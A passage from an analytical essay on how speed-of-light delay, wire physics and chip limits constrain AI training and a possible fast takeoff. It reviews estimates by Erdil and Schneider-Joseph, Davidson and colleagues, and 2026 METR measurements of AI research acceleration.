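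If all the parts of a computer have to exchange signals within one step, the computer's maximum width halves each time its speed doubles, because light travels half as far in each step. A machine that started out 30 centimetres wide would be about as wide as a single silicon atom after 30 halvings, so a real machine would have to stop shrinking before then. Designers can relax the requirement by letting distant parts communicate less often.

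### Wires much slower than light

Thin wires delay signals far more than the speed of light does. Before the far end of a wire can change from 0 to 1, current has to charge the wire through the wire's own resistance. Resistance and capacitance are both proportional to the wire's length L, so the delay is roughly

t = rcL²,

where r and c are the resistance and capacitance per unit of length. A wire twice as long has four times the delay.

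Making a wire narrower and thinner slows the signals it carries. A wire a tenth as wide and a tenth as thick has a hundredth of the cross-section, so each millimetre has a hundred times the resistance, while its capacitance hardly changes. The 1997 appendix from the National Academies gives the delay for a wire one millimetre long. On a chip with features of 1 micrometre, the delay was about 1 picosecond (a trillionth of a second), a tenth of the time a transistor took to switch. With features of 0.1 micrometres, it would be 100 picoseconds, at least ten times the transistor's delay, and the signal would travel at about a thirtieth of the speed of light. Charging the wire would also take about 1,200 times as much energy as switching the smallest transistor.

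Markov (2014) reports in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that transistors caused most of a chip's delay until about 2000, and that wires have caused most of it since. Thick wires are faster but take up more room, so chips have many layers of wiring, with thin wires for short connections and thick ones for long distances. Even on a thick wire, a signal can take longer than a clock cycle to cross a chip. In the National Academies' example, it takes 0.46 nanoseconds to cross a 3-centimetre chip, while a 3-gigahertz cycle lasts 0.33 nanoseconds.

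Designers speed up long thin wires with repeaters, small amplifiers that divide a wire into short segments. Without repeaters, the delay grows with the square of the wire's length, so if a signal takes 100 picoseconds to cross one millimetre, it would take 10,000 to cross 10 millimetres. With a repeater at every millimetre, the signal crosses ten segments of 100 picoseconds each. If each repeater adds 10 picoseconds, the total is 1,100, and the delay is now proportional to the length. But repeaters take up space and use power, and Markov estimated in 2014 that they made up 50 to 80 percent of all the gates (basic logic circuits) in fast chips.

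Chips can also be designed to need fewer long wires. Processors keep copies of frequently used data in small memories beside the arithmetic units. Reading from these memories takes a few cycles, while reading from a separate memory chip takes a couple of hundred. Dividing a chip into many cores also helps, because most signals then stay inside one core. The National Academies' appendix called for designs of this kind in 1997, such as systolic arrays, which are grids of simple processors that pass data only to their neighbours. Google's AI chips use such grids for most of their arithmetic.

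### Why space is a tighter limit than energy

The same appendix compared three fundamental limits: the random motion of electrons due to heat, quantum uncertainty and the speed of light. It called the speed of light "the most binding fundamental limit". The first two set minimum energies for switching a transistor, but practical circuits needed orders of magnitude more energy than either minimum. Pulses on the best long wires already travelled at close to half the speed of light, leaving room for at most a twofold improvement.

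Markov cites estimates, based on energy and other basic physics, under which Moore's law could continue for 150 or even 600 years, while the industry expected it to last only another 10 to 20. Limits that loose hardly constrain engineers. He gives a result that David Fisher published in 1988 as one of the few reasonably tight limits. Signals travel at a finite speed, so in t steps a result can draw only on parts within a distance proportional to t. A flat machine has about t² such parts, and each can perform at most t operations in that time, for a total of at most about t³. A calculation that needs T operations therefore takes at least about T^(1/3) steps on a flat machine and T^(1/4) on a three-dimensional one, however many processors it has.

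For a trillion operations, these minimums are about 10,000 and 1,000 steps. If signals took no time, enough processors could add a trillion numbers in 40 rounds. The result ignores constant factors, so it is better at showing how the minimum grows with problem size than at predicting the time for a particular problem. Markov also notes that present chips are so far from the energy limits that there is more to gain from saving energy than from using space better.

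### Delay between machines

The largest AI models run on many chips, so signals also have to travel between machines. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), puts the speed of signals in optical fibre at about 70 percent of the speed of light. At that speed, a signal takes about 0.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel through 100 metres of fibre. A 2-gigahertz chip completes roughly 1,000 clock cycles in that time.

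Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" in connecting AI chips. The company built its data centre near Atlanta on two floors to shorten the cables between racks of chips. Each rack holds up to 72 closely linked chips, and the site is designed to work as one computer with hundreds of thousands of chips.

But the speed of light accounts for only a small part of the present delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, put the delay for a single message between machines at about 1 microsecond. Combining results from eight chips in one machine takes about 10 microseconds, although light could cross the machine in a few nanoseconds. Switches, software and the chips' own start-up times cause most of the delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also found that a single matrix multiplication, the main operation in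 AI, took at least 4.5 microseconds on Nvidia's A100 chip, however small it was. Shorter cables will matter more if engineers reduce these other delays.

These delays limit how fast a single AI can write. Suppose a model has 100 layers, with two matrix multiplications in each, and its chips have to exchange results after every multiplication. If each multiplication and exchange takes 9 microseconds, each token takes 1.8 milliseconds, which is about 560 tokens per second. If the speed of light were the only source of delay in the exchanges and the machine were 10 metres wide, all 200 exchanges would take about 10 microseconds. The arithmetic, estimated earlier at 34,000 clock ticks, would add about 17 microseconds, giving a maximum of roughly 38,000 tokens per second. This is 50 times the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras's chips. Without signal travel, it would be 80 times.

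### How large a training run can be

Training a model also has to happen partly in sequence. At each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program uses its errors to adjust the model's weights. The next step uses the adjusted weights, so it cannot start until the current one finishes. Developers can divide the work within a step among many chips, but each chip then has less to calculate and spends more of its time exchanging data.

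Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied how far this division can go. They built a mathematical model and a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run among a given number of chips. The simulator can split the batch, the layers, the tables of weights within a layer, and the sub-networks that some models contain. They assumed that a run may last three months and that chips never fail.

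One analysis found two thresholds for training runs on Nvidia's H100 chips. Beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the chips spend so much time moving data that the hardware loses more than a fifth of its normal efficiency. Adding chips still speeds up the run, but less efficiently. At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, a run can no longer finish in three months, no matter how many chips are used.

The second threshold follows from counting the steps that must happen in order. A common rule is to train a model with N weights on 20N tokens. With batches of B tokens, this takes 20N/B steps. Each step passes through L layers forwards and then backwards, with two successive multiplications per layer in each direction. If a multiplication and its exchange of data take a time d, the whole run takes at least

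(20N/B) × 4Ld = 80NLd/B.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds. With these values, the largest model that can be trained in three months has about 440 trillion weights. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so a model with N weights trained on 20N tokens needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, or roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP for a model of this size.

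The total grows with the square of N, so a tenfold reduction in delay would allow a run 100 times as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that technology like today's could reduce delay by more than a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* adds that delay has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware. Raising the first threshold substantially would also require faster links between chips. In the simulations, a tenfold reduction in delay raised that threshold only to 10^29 FLOP, and giving all chips the fast links normally found within one machine raised it to 4 × 10^29. Both changes together raised it to 5 × 10^31.

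All these figures could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, and money may run out first. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP on H100s would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

The formula also gives the shortest possible training time for a model. The largest run in Epoch AI's public figures, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the same assumptions, unlimited chips could finish a run of that size in about ten hours. Using the chips efficiently would take about three times as long and require some 2 million B200s, even with unlimited bandwidth (the amount of data a connection carries per second). Such runs therefore last months for reasons other than delay.

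### What has changed since 2024

The batch size is the assumption that matters most, since larger batches mean fewer steps. Beyond a certain point, however, extra text in a batch adds little information about how to change the weights. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that an earlier formula describes this trade-off well:

- The number of steps is S_min × (1 + B_crit/B).
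- The amount of text is D_min × (1 + B/B_crit).

S_min and D_min are the smallest numbers of steps and tokens that training can take at any batch size, and B_crit is the critical batch size. At B_crit, training takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum tokens. Batches ten times larger reduce the steps to 1.1 times the minimum but require 11 times the minimum tokens.

Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, so four times as much text allows batches twice as large, and the number of steps only doubles. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed slower growth. When Epoch AI put a similar result from another group into their model, the first threshold rose from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. The evidence comes from small models, and Bergsma and colleagues trained none with more than 3.3 billion weights,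 so applying it to the largest runs is a long extrapolation. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical size is near zero at the start of training, rises quickly and then levels off. It also reports that a model with a billion weights needed 43 percent fewer steps, and did slightly better, when batches started small and grew during training.

Hardware has moved in the same direction. The simulations assumed machines with eight closely linked chips, while Microsoft's racks link up to 72. If training runs grew about fivefold a year from Grok 4's size, they would reach the original threshold in a little over two years and the revised one in more than five.

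Newer training methods add other sequential work. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and then learns from their scores. At 100 tokens per second, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 17 minutes, no matter how many chips developers use. A thousand such rounds in a row take more than 11 days, unless developers begin each round before the last one has finished. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) explains that larger batches can shorten this training because chips can generate twice as many answers in less than twice the time. Larger batches reduce the number of rounds needed, but the model still has to write the answers in each round before it can learn from them.

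*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) gives an extreme example of a training run limited by time rather than by the supply of chips. It extrapolates a method of training repeatedly on the same text to a run that would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s, which a large company could easily afford. More chips could shorten the run, but larger batches may worsen the result, and dividing the model further adds communication. The paper calls its estimates illustrative because they go far beyond anything its researchers measured.

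### Shorter paths and wider connections

Stacking chips shortens the wires between them. Fisher's result implies that a calculation that takes at least t steps on a flat machine takes at least about t^(3/4) steps in three dimensions. Markov calls this gain significant but not dramatic, and achieving it requires an unlimited number of layers. With two or three layers, the main benefits are better connections to memory and the ability to combine different kinds of chip. Taller stacks are also hard to cool, because heat from the inner layers has to pass through the outer ones.

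Wafer-sized chips such as Cerebras's avoid many of the cables and switches that connect ordinary chips. But a chip about 21 centimetres wide is too large for a signal to cross in one clock cycle. Light takes 0.7 nanoseconds to cross it, longer than the 0.5-nanosecond cycle of a 2-gigahertz chip, and real signals are slower than light. Its cores therefore communicate mostly with their neighbours.

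Optical links carry more data than copper wires and use less energy over long distances. Signals travel much faster in them than in the thin wires on a chip, but not necessarily faster than in a good copper cable, where Sandberg says they move at 50 to 99 percent of the speed of light. Light travels about 30 percent slower in glass fibre than in a vacuum, and hollow-core fibres avoid most of that loss by carrying it through air. After that, engineers can reduce the travel time only by shortening the path.

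Microsoft has also connected its Atlanta site by fibre to one in Wisconsin, about 1,000 kilometres away. A signal takes roughly 5 milliseconds each way. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that training spread over several sites could draw enough power for runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. With batches of 4 million tokens, a three-month run at the lower end would have about 120 milliseconds for each step, leaving time for one exchange between the sites. At the upper end, each step would last 12 milliseconds, and a round trip would take roughly 10 of them.

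### Light delay for fast minds

The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second, so one takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. A machine that thought a million times as fast would have 1.5 nanoseconds for the same crossing. Light covers 45 centimetres in that time, and a signal at half the speed of light covers 22. A brain-sized machine could therefore run about a million times as fast as a brain before signal delays took up a larger share of its thinking time than they do in a brain.

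| Speed compared with a brain | Largest machine with brain-like delays | Distance light covers in a subjective second | Subjective time for light to circle the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 450 metres | 300 kilometres | 2 minutes |
| 1 million times | 45 centimetres | 300 metres | 1.5 days |
| 1 billion times | 0.45 millimetres | 30 centimetres | 4 years |

A millionfold speedup is 20 doublings, which AI researchers in Yudkowsky's series reach two minutes before the end of the fourth year. If their hardware were as compact as a brain, the speed of light would not slow them down before then. Present hardware is far more spread out. A mind that occupied a hall 100 metres long could run only about 4,500 times as fast as a brain, or 12 doublings, before its signal delays became longer than a brain's relative to its speed. This comparison is rough, because AI systems need not share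 the brain's pattern of communication.

Sandberg found that processing is still far from its physical limits but communication is already close to them. He estimated that computers switch about five orders of magnitude more slowly than ordinary matter allows. Above roughly 10^15 switches per second, the energy involved would start to break chemical bonds. At that rate, light travels 300 nanometres per switching step. A sphere of that width contains fewer than a billion silicon atoms, far fewer than the transistors in a single B200. A computer could approach the switching limit only if it were tiny or if most of its parts worked for many steps without receiving signals from one another.

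*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay from about 2011 on the forum LessWrong, considers what the speed-of-light limit would mean for societies of fast minds. At a million times human speed, conversation would be possible only within a building, and reaching a distant website would take a subjective day or two. The essay expects such minds to split into separate cultures, as people did when messages took months to arrive. It also argues that a mind running at a billion times human speed would have to fit inside a desktop computer. The mind would have to be even smaller than that, because the essay's figures for how far light travels in the time available to such a mind are ten times too high.

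Slow communication would interfere less with research than with conversation. A researcher in Atlanta thinking a million times as fast as a human would wait just under three subjective hours for a colleague in Wisconsin to answer a question, even if the colleague replied immediately. Human scientists have collaborated by post with much longer delays. The speed of light therefore limits the size of a single fast mind much more than the size of a community of fast researchers.

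## What a hardware plateau would do to a fast takeoff

If chips are close to their limits, it seems to follow that AI progress will soon slow down. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post from about 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this at length. Its author has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and reasons roughly as follows:

1. Growth in processing power is what made the growth of AI possible.
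2. Chips are reaching their physical limits.
3. AI progress will therefore level off, probably near the level of human knowledge.

The post starts from the fact that nothing grows exponentially forever, just as bacteria multiply only until they reach the edge of the dish. Better algorithms could make up for slower chips for a while, but the author expects the gains to shrink, as they did for sorting algorithms. The author adds that AI developers have already used much of the best text, that testing ideas in the real world is slow, and that even a very intelligent machine could not predict a chaotic world. Any one of these obstacles would be enough to end exponential growth.

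### Testing the premises

Every exponential trend ends, but we can't infer from that how high this one will go first. A commenter called Thomas agreed that the curve would be S-shaped, but expected it to level off far above human ability. He noted that neurons fire at most about 100 times a second and that a human brain has to fit through the birth canal, limits that computers don't have.

Faster chips have also contributed less to AI progress than the argument assumes. By the figures given earlier, they accounted for about 15 percent of the recent growth in effective compute. The rest came from more chips, longer training and better software.

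How close chips are to their limits depends on the measure. Clock speeds have barely risen since 2004, but current technology still has room for about seven more doublings in operations per joule. The post quotes a former Intel chief executive, who said in 2015 that doublings were taking closer to two and a half years than two. It also quotes a forecast that Moore's law would end by around 2025. Progress did slow, but chips did not stop improving in 2025.

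The argument about data does not depend on chips, and the author fell back on it when critics challenged the rest. The author told one critic that infinite computing power would get little more out of a small collection of handwritten digits than the best existing programs do. Thomas had pointed out that people learn from much less data than language models, so better algorithms must be possible. A person takes in perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while leading models train on more than ten trillion tokens. The author answered that evolution may have done much of the brain's learning in advance, and that new knowledge would still have to come from slow experiments.

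Developers have since found a way around part of this limit. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a model's answers, so the model can learn from its own successful attempts. The objection is stronger for subjects where only an experiment can show whether an answer is right.

### A ceiling on the doubling series

Suppose chips do reach a physical limit, and computing speed stops rising after eight doublings. That is close to one estimate of how far energy efficiency can improve beyond Nvidia's H100, which was 7.6 doublings. In Yudkowsky's series, AI researchers complete eight doublings after 4(1 − 2^−8) = 3.98 years. Without a ceiling, their speed would become infinite less than six days later. The ceiling limits their final speed to 256 times the starting speed, but they reach that speed on the same day as they would without it.

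Fixed delays affect the timing much more than a ceiling does. The next table combines the two, using the earlier assumption that some share of each two-year cycle consists of steps that nobody can think through faster:

| Ceiling | Final speed | Years to reach it with no delays | With a tenth of each cycle fixed | With half of each cycle fixed | At the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 8 times | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 6 |
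| 8 doublings | 256 times | 3.98 | 5.2 | 10 | 16 |
| 20 doublings | about 1 million times | 4.0 | 7.6 | 22 | 40 |

Real limits would probably slow progress gradually instead of stopping it all at once. In the continuous version of the argument, speed s grows at the rate ks², where k is 0.347 per year. A gradual ceiling at speed S changes this to

ds/dt = ks²(1 − s/S).

With S at 256, speed reaches 99 percent of the ceiling after 2.99 years. With an abrupt ceiling, it reaches the full 256 after 2.87 years. The difference is about six weeks, because the researchers are already very fast by the time progress becomes difficult.

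A ceiling on speed does delay any result the researchers have not reached when speed stops rising. In Chalmers's combined example, machines become 10 percent more intelligent every two subjective years and need 49 generations to reach a hundred times human intelligence. If speed stops rising after eight doublings, each of the remaining 41 generations takes just under three days, and the total is 4.3 years. If it stops after five doublings, each remaining generation takes more than three weeks, and the total is 6.6 years. The second case may be more realistic for a single mind, since the earlier rough estimate was that signal delays leave room for only five or six doublings over the fastest current systems. Both totals assume that gains in intelligence require only thought and never become harder to find.

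### Stalls at different times

Progress might also stall and later resume, as in the ten-year gap that Yudkowsky imagined in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. The researchers experience the full ten years whenever the gap comes, but its length in calendar time depends on how fast they already think:

| Doublings before the stall | Researchers' speed | Length of the stall | Years until speed becomes infinite |
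|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 years | 14 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 years | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 months | 5.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 weeks | 4.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 2 weeks | 4.04 |

If chip progress stalls before AI can do chip research, AI cannot shorten the stall, and human researchers have to end it at human speed. If they never do, this particular feedback loop cannot start. AI might still reach human level on existing chips through better software. Nvidia's B200 already falls within the range of computing speeds that Carlsmith thought might match a brain, so it is unclear whether a halt in chip progress today would keep AI below human level.

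The table also assumes that thinking alone can end a stall, which was not true of the search for a replacement for silicon dioxide. If building and testing devices takes up half of a ten-year gap and cannot go faster, researchers who think 256 times as fast as humans still need five years and a week.

### Whether something will replace silicon

Kurzweil answers the plateau argument by saying that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits. He traced computing per dollar through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Progress within each technology eventually slowed, but computing per dollar kept growing exponentially across the series for a century. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next and favoured carbon nanotubes as the material. Solomonoff relied on the same pattern in 1985 and called it "a faith".

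Five technologies allow only four successions, and this small sample is biased because a list of technologies that took over leaves out those that did not. IBM, for example, worked on superconducting switches from the 1960s until 1983, when it ended its main project. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray built his Cray-3 from gallium arsenide, in which electrons move several times as fast as in silicon, but his company delivered only one before going bankrupt in 1995. In 2019, researchers at MIT made a working processor from carbon nanotubes, with about 14,000 transistors. The molybdenum disulfide processor of 2025 had fewer than half as many.

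Silicon may still have a successor despite these failures. It improved so quickly that any competing technology had to surpass a standard that kept rising, and IBM gave up on superconductors partly for this reason. If silicon stopped improving, its competitors would have time to catch up. But they would start far behind, and TSMC now needs five to seven years to bring even a new silicon process into mass production. A gap of several years between silicon's plateau and its successor therefore seems more likely than the smooth transition in Kurzweil's chart.

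Graphics processors are the best recent example in his favour. After clock speeds stalled, they kept throughput growing by doing thousands of operations at once. But they are also made of silicon, and they did not restore the growth of serial speed.

### Three feedback loops and the room in each

Better chips are only one way to get more effective compute. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production. A plateau in chip quality would end only the chip technology loop.

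Davidson and colleagues also estimate how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. Their unit is the order of magnitude of effective compute:

| Loop | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 (range 9 to 17) | about 50% | Finding better algorithms without more computing power for experiments |
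| Chip technology | about 6, of which 2 with present technology | about 65% | Replacing silicon, then waiting for factories to adopt the replacement |
| Chip production | about 5 on Earth, plus 9 with solar power from space | about 80% | Robots that can build factories, which now takes years |

Davidson and colleagues base their software estimate on human learning. They put the computation in a person's lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP and assume that training the first human-level AI takes 10^29 FLOP, so matching human efficiency would reduce training compute by five orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because brains are probably far from optimal. For example, people spend little of their lives on focused study and have to share what they know through language.

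This is the largest and most speculative of the estimates. It depends on how inefficient the first human-level AI is. If training that AI took only 10^27 FLOP, it would already be 100 times closer to human efficiency, and the midpoint would drop from 13 to 11 orders of magnitude. The additional 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are a judgement about possible algorithms that nobody has seen.

For chip production, Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, a share that could perhaps grow 100-fold. They think solar power on Earth could multiply the total energy supply by another 3,000, for a combined factor of 300,000. But the world uses about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is roughly two thirds of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Using a hundredth of that sunlight would allow chip production to grow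 by about three and a half orders of magnitude instead of five. The further nine orders of magnitude would require capturing all the energy the sun gives off.

If chips stopped improving immediately, the total possible gain on Earth would fall from about 24 orders of magnitude to 18. If they first reached the limits of present technology, it would fall to 20. Davidson and colleagues count every three orders of magnitude as one jump in ability like the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4, so an immediate plateau would remove two of eight jumps. This assumes that more computing will keep improving ability at the past rate, which becomes more doubtful with every order of magnitude.

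The loops also differ in how soon AI could run them. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because AI companies can record their own work and test the results on a computer. Chip researchers pass much of their knowledge from person to person, so AI has less to learn from, and many of their experiments are physical. Chip production would probably come last, because robotics has progressed more slowly than other parts of AI.

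A chip plateau best fits what Davidson and colleagues call the bumpy scenario. In that scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. Further progress then requires better chips and new factories, and is slow at first but later becomes very fast. People would have a pause after the first burst, although AI would already be much more capable than at the start.

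In the economic model GATE, research spending improves both chips and software with diminishing returns, up to a maximum for each. The maximum for chips is about 60,000 times the computing per dollar of a B200, or 16 doublings. That is well beyond what present technology seems to allow, so the model implicitly assumes a successor to today's chips. Because of these maximums, the model cannot reach infinity however strong the feedback is.

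### A takeoff on existing chips

The plateau argument would be much weaker if software alone could drive a fast takeoff. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a case in which AI could do all the work of AI researchers but the number and quality of chips stayed fixed. This is a stricter limit than a plateau in chip quality, during which factories could still make more chips of the same kind.

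Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Eth and Davidson estimated that the computers that train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon millions. Even if each copy were much less productive than a person, research effort could grow greatly without new chips. Software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and they guessed that the AI researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

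Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. This is the same doubling argument, with better software in place of better chips.

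The threshold is the same as for chips, a return to research (r) of 1, meaning that efficiency doubles once for each doubling of research effort. For image recognition software, r was about 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). The figure for chess programs was 0.8. Eth and Davidson raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing.

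That range includes very different futures. Suppose the first doubling takes a month:

- With an r of 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity after about three and a half months.
- With an r of 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer than the last. Software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in the first ten months.
- With an r of 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last. The first three doublings take seven months, and the fourth takes another eight.

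Even if progress fizzles, the first year could therefore bring large gains.

The main objection is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them. Eth and Davidson reply that with more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And with so much labour available, AI researchers could plan each experiment more carefully and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

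These replies are reasonable but do not fully answer the objection, because some algorithms show their advantages only at large scale. As computers grew more powerful, past researchers could look for improvements that worked at each new scale. If chips stopped improving, researchers would run out of these easy discoveries. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this and regard the question as open.

Training time is another obstacle. If every doubling of software efficiency required a separate three-month training run, efficiency could double at most four times a year. This 16-fold annual gain compares with almost tenfold annual growth in effective compute before research was automated. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each gain to shorten the next run. After a 30-fold improvement, for example, they could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the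 time. Some improvements, such as better instructions and tools for a finished model, need no long training run. By Ord's result, any minimum cycle length would still rule out a singularity, but a minimum of a few days would allow a very fast takeoff.

### What the measurements of 2026 add

Several measurements from autumn 2026 bear on how fast AI can improve without better chips, but none held computing power fixed.

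The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling much faster than the cost of computing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which they estimate is six times the pace for computing. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science, for example, fell 725-fold in under 18 months. At its long-run rate, the price of computing would have fallen only about 1.5-fold in that time.

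This is strong evidence that developers can get far more out of the same chips. But the best models might not keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, because developers often train small, cheap models on the output of larger ones, which took enormous amounts of computing to train. The figures also reflect prices, which can fall because companies accept lower profits or sell at a loss. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance fell 75-fold a year at first but less than fivefold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can charge extra until competitors catch up.

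*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) bears more directly on the shortage of computing for experiments. It tested 20 AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI program, the same for every model, wrote the code. The study measured how much computing each model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, and efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

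A factor of 2.3 equals about three years of improvement in computing per dollar at the long-run rate. This supports the reply that better-chosen experiments can make up for scarce chips. But the test used only eight problems, so the confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and the models' final scores showed no similar acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the research problems, so the test doesn't cover choosing what to work on. And however well experiments are chosen, it still takes a large one to test whether a method works at large scale.

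Evidence from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, supports the same conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI speeds up research there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main findings: since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's work probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

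Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considered what this implies for a takeoff on fixed chips. Research labour had begun to grow faster while computing power had not, and progress roughly doubled in speed. If computing were already a strict bottleneck, the extra labour would have made little difference. Davidson therefore ruled out the strongest version of the objection, but he still thought that a shortage of computing could slow progress later. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period, so the result does not show what would happen if it stopped. Davidson considered an intelligence explosion more likely than before but wrote that it "still could go either way". He expected full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration.

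METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At its long-run rate, computing per dollar would have improved by a factor of about 1.6 over those 20 months. Better chips alone clearly do not explain the growth, but companies were also buying many more chips, and the time horizon does not separate the effect of that spending from the effect of better software.

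Long time horizons on tests may also exaggerate what AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than test problems, and success is often harder to judge.

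Some of METR's newer tasks depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A possible successor to silicon takes months to manufacture and test, so rapid progress in programming is only weak evidence that AI could soon end a hardware plateau.
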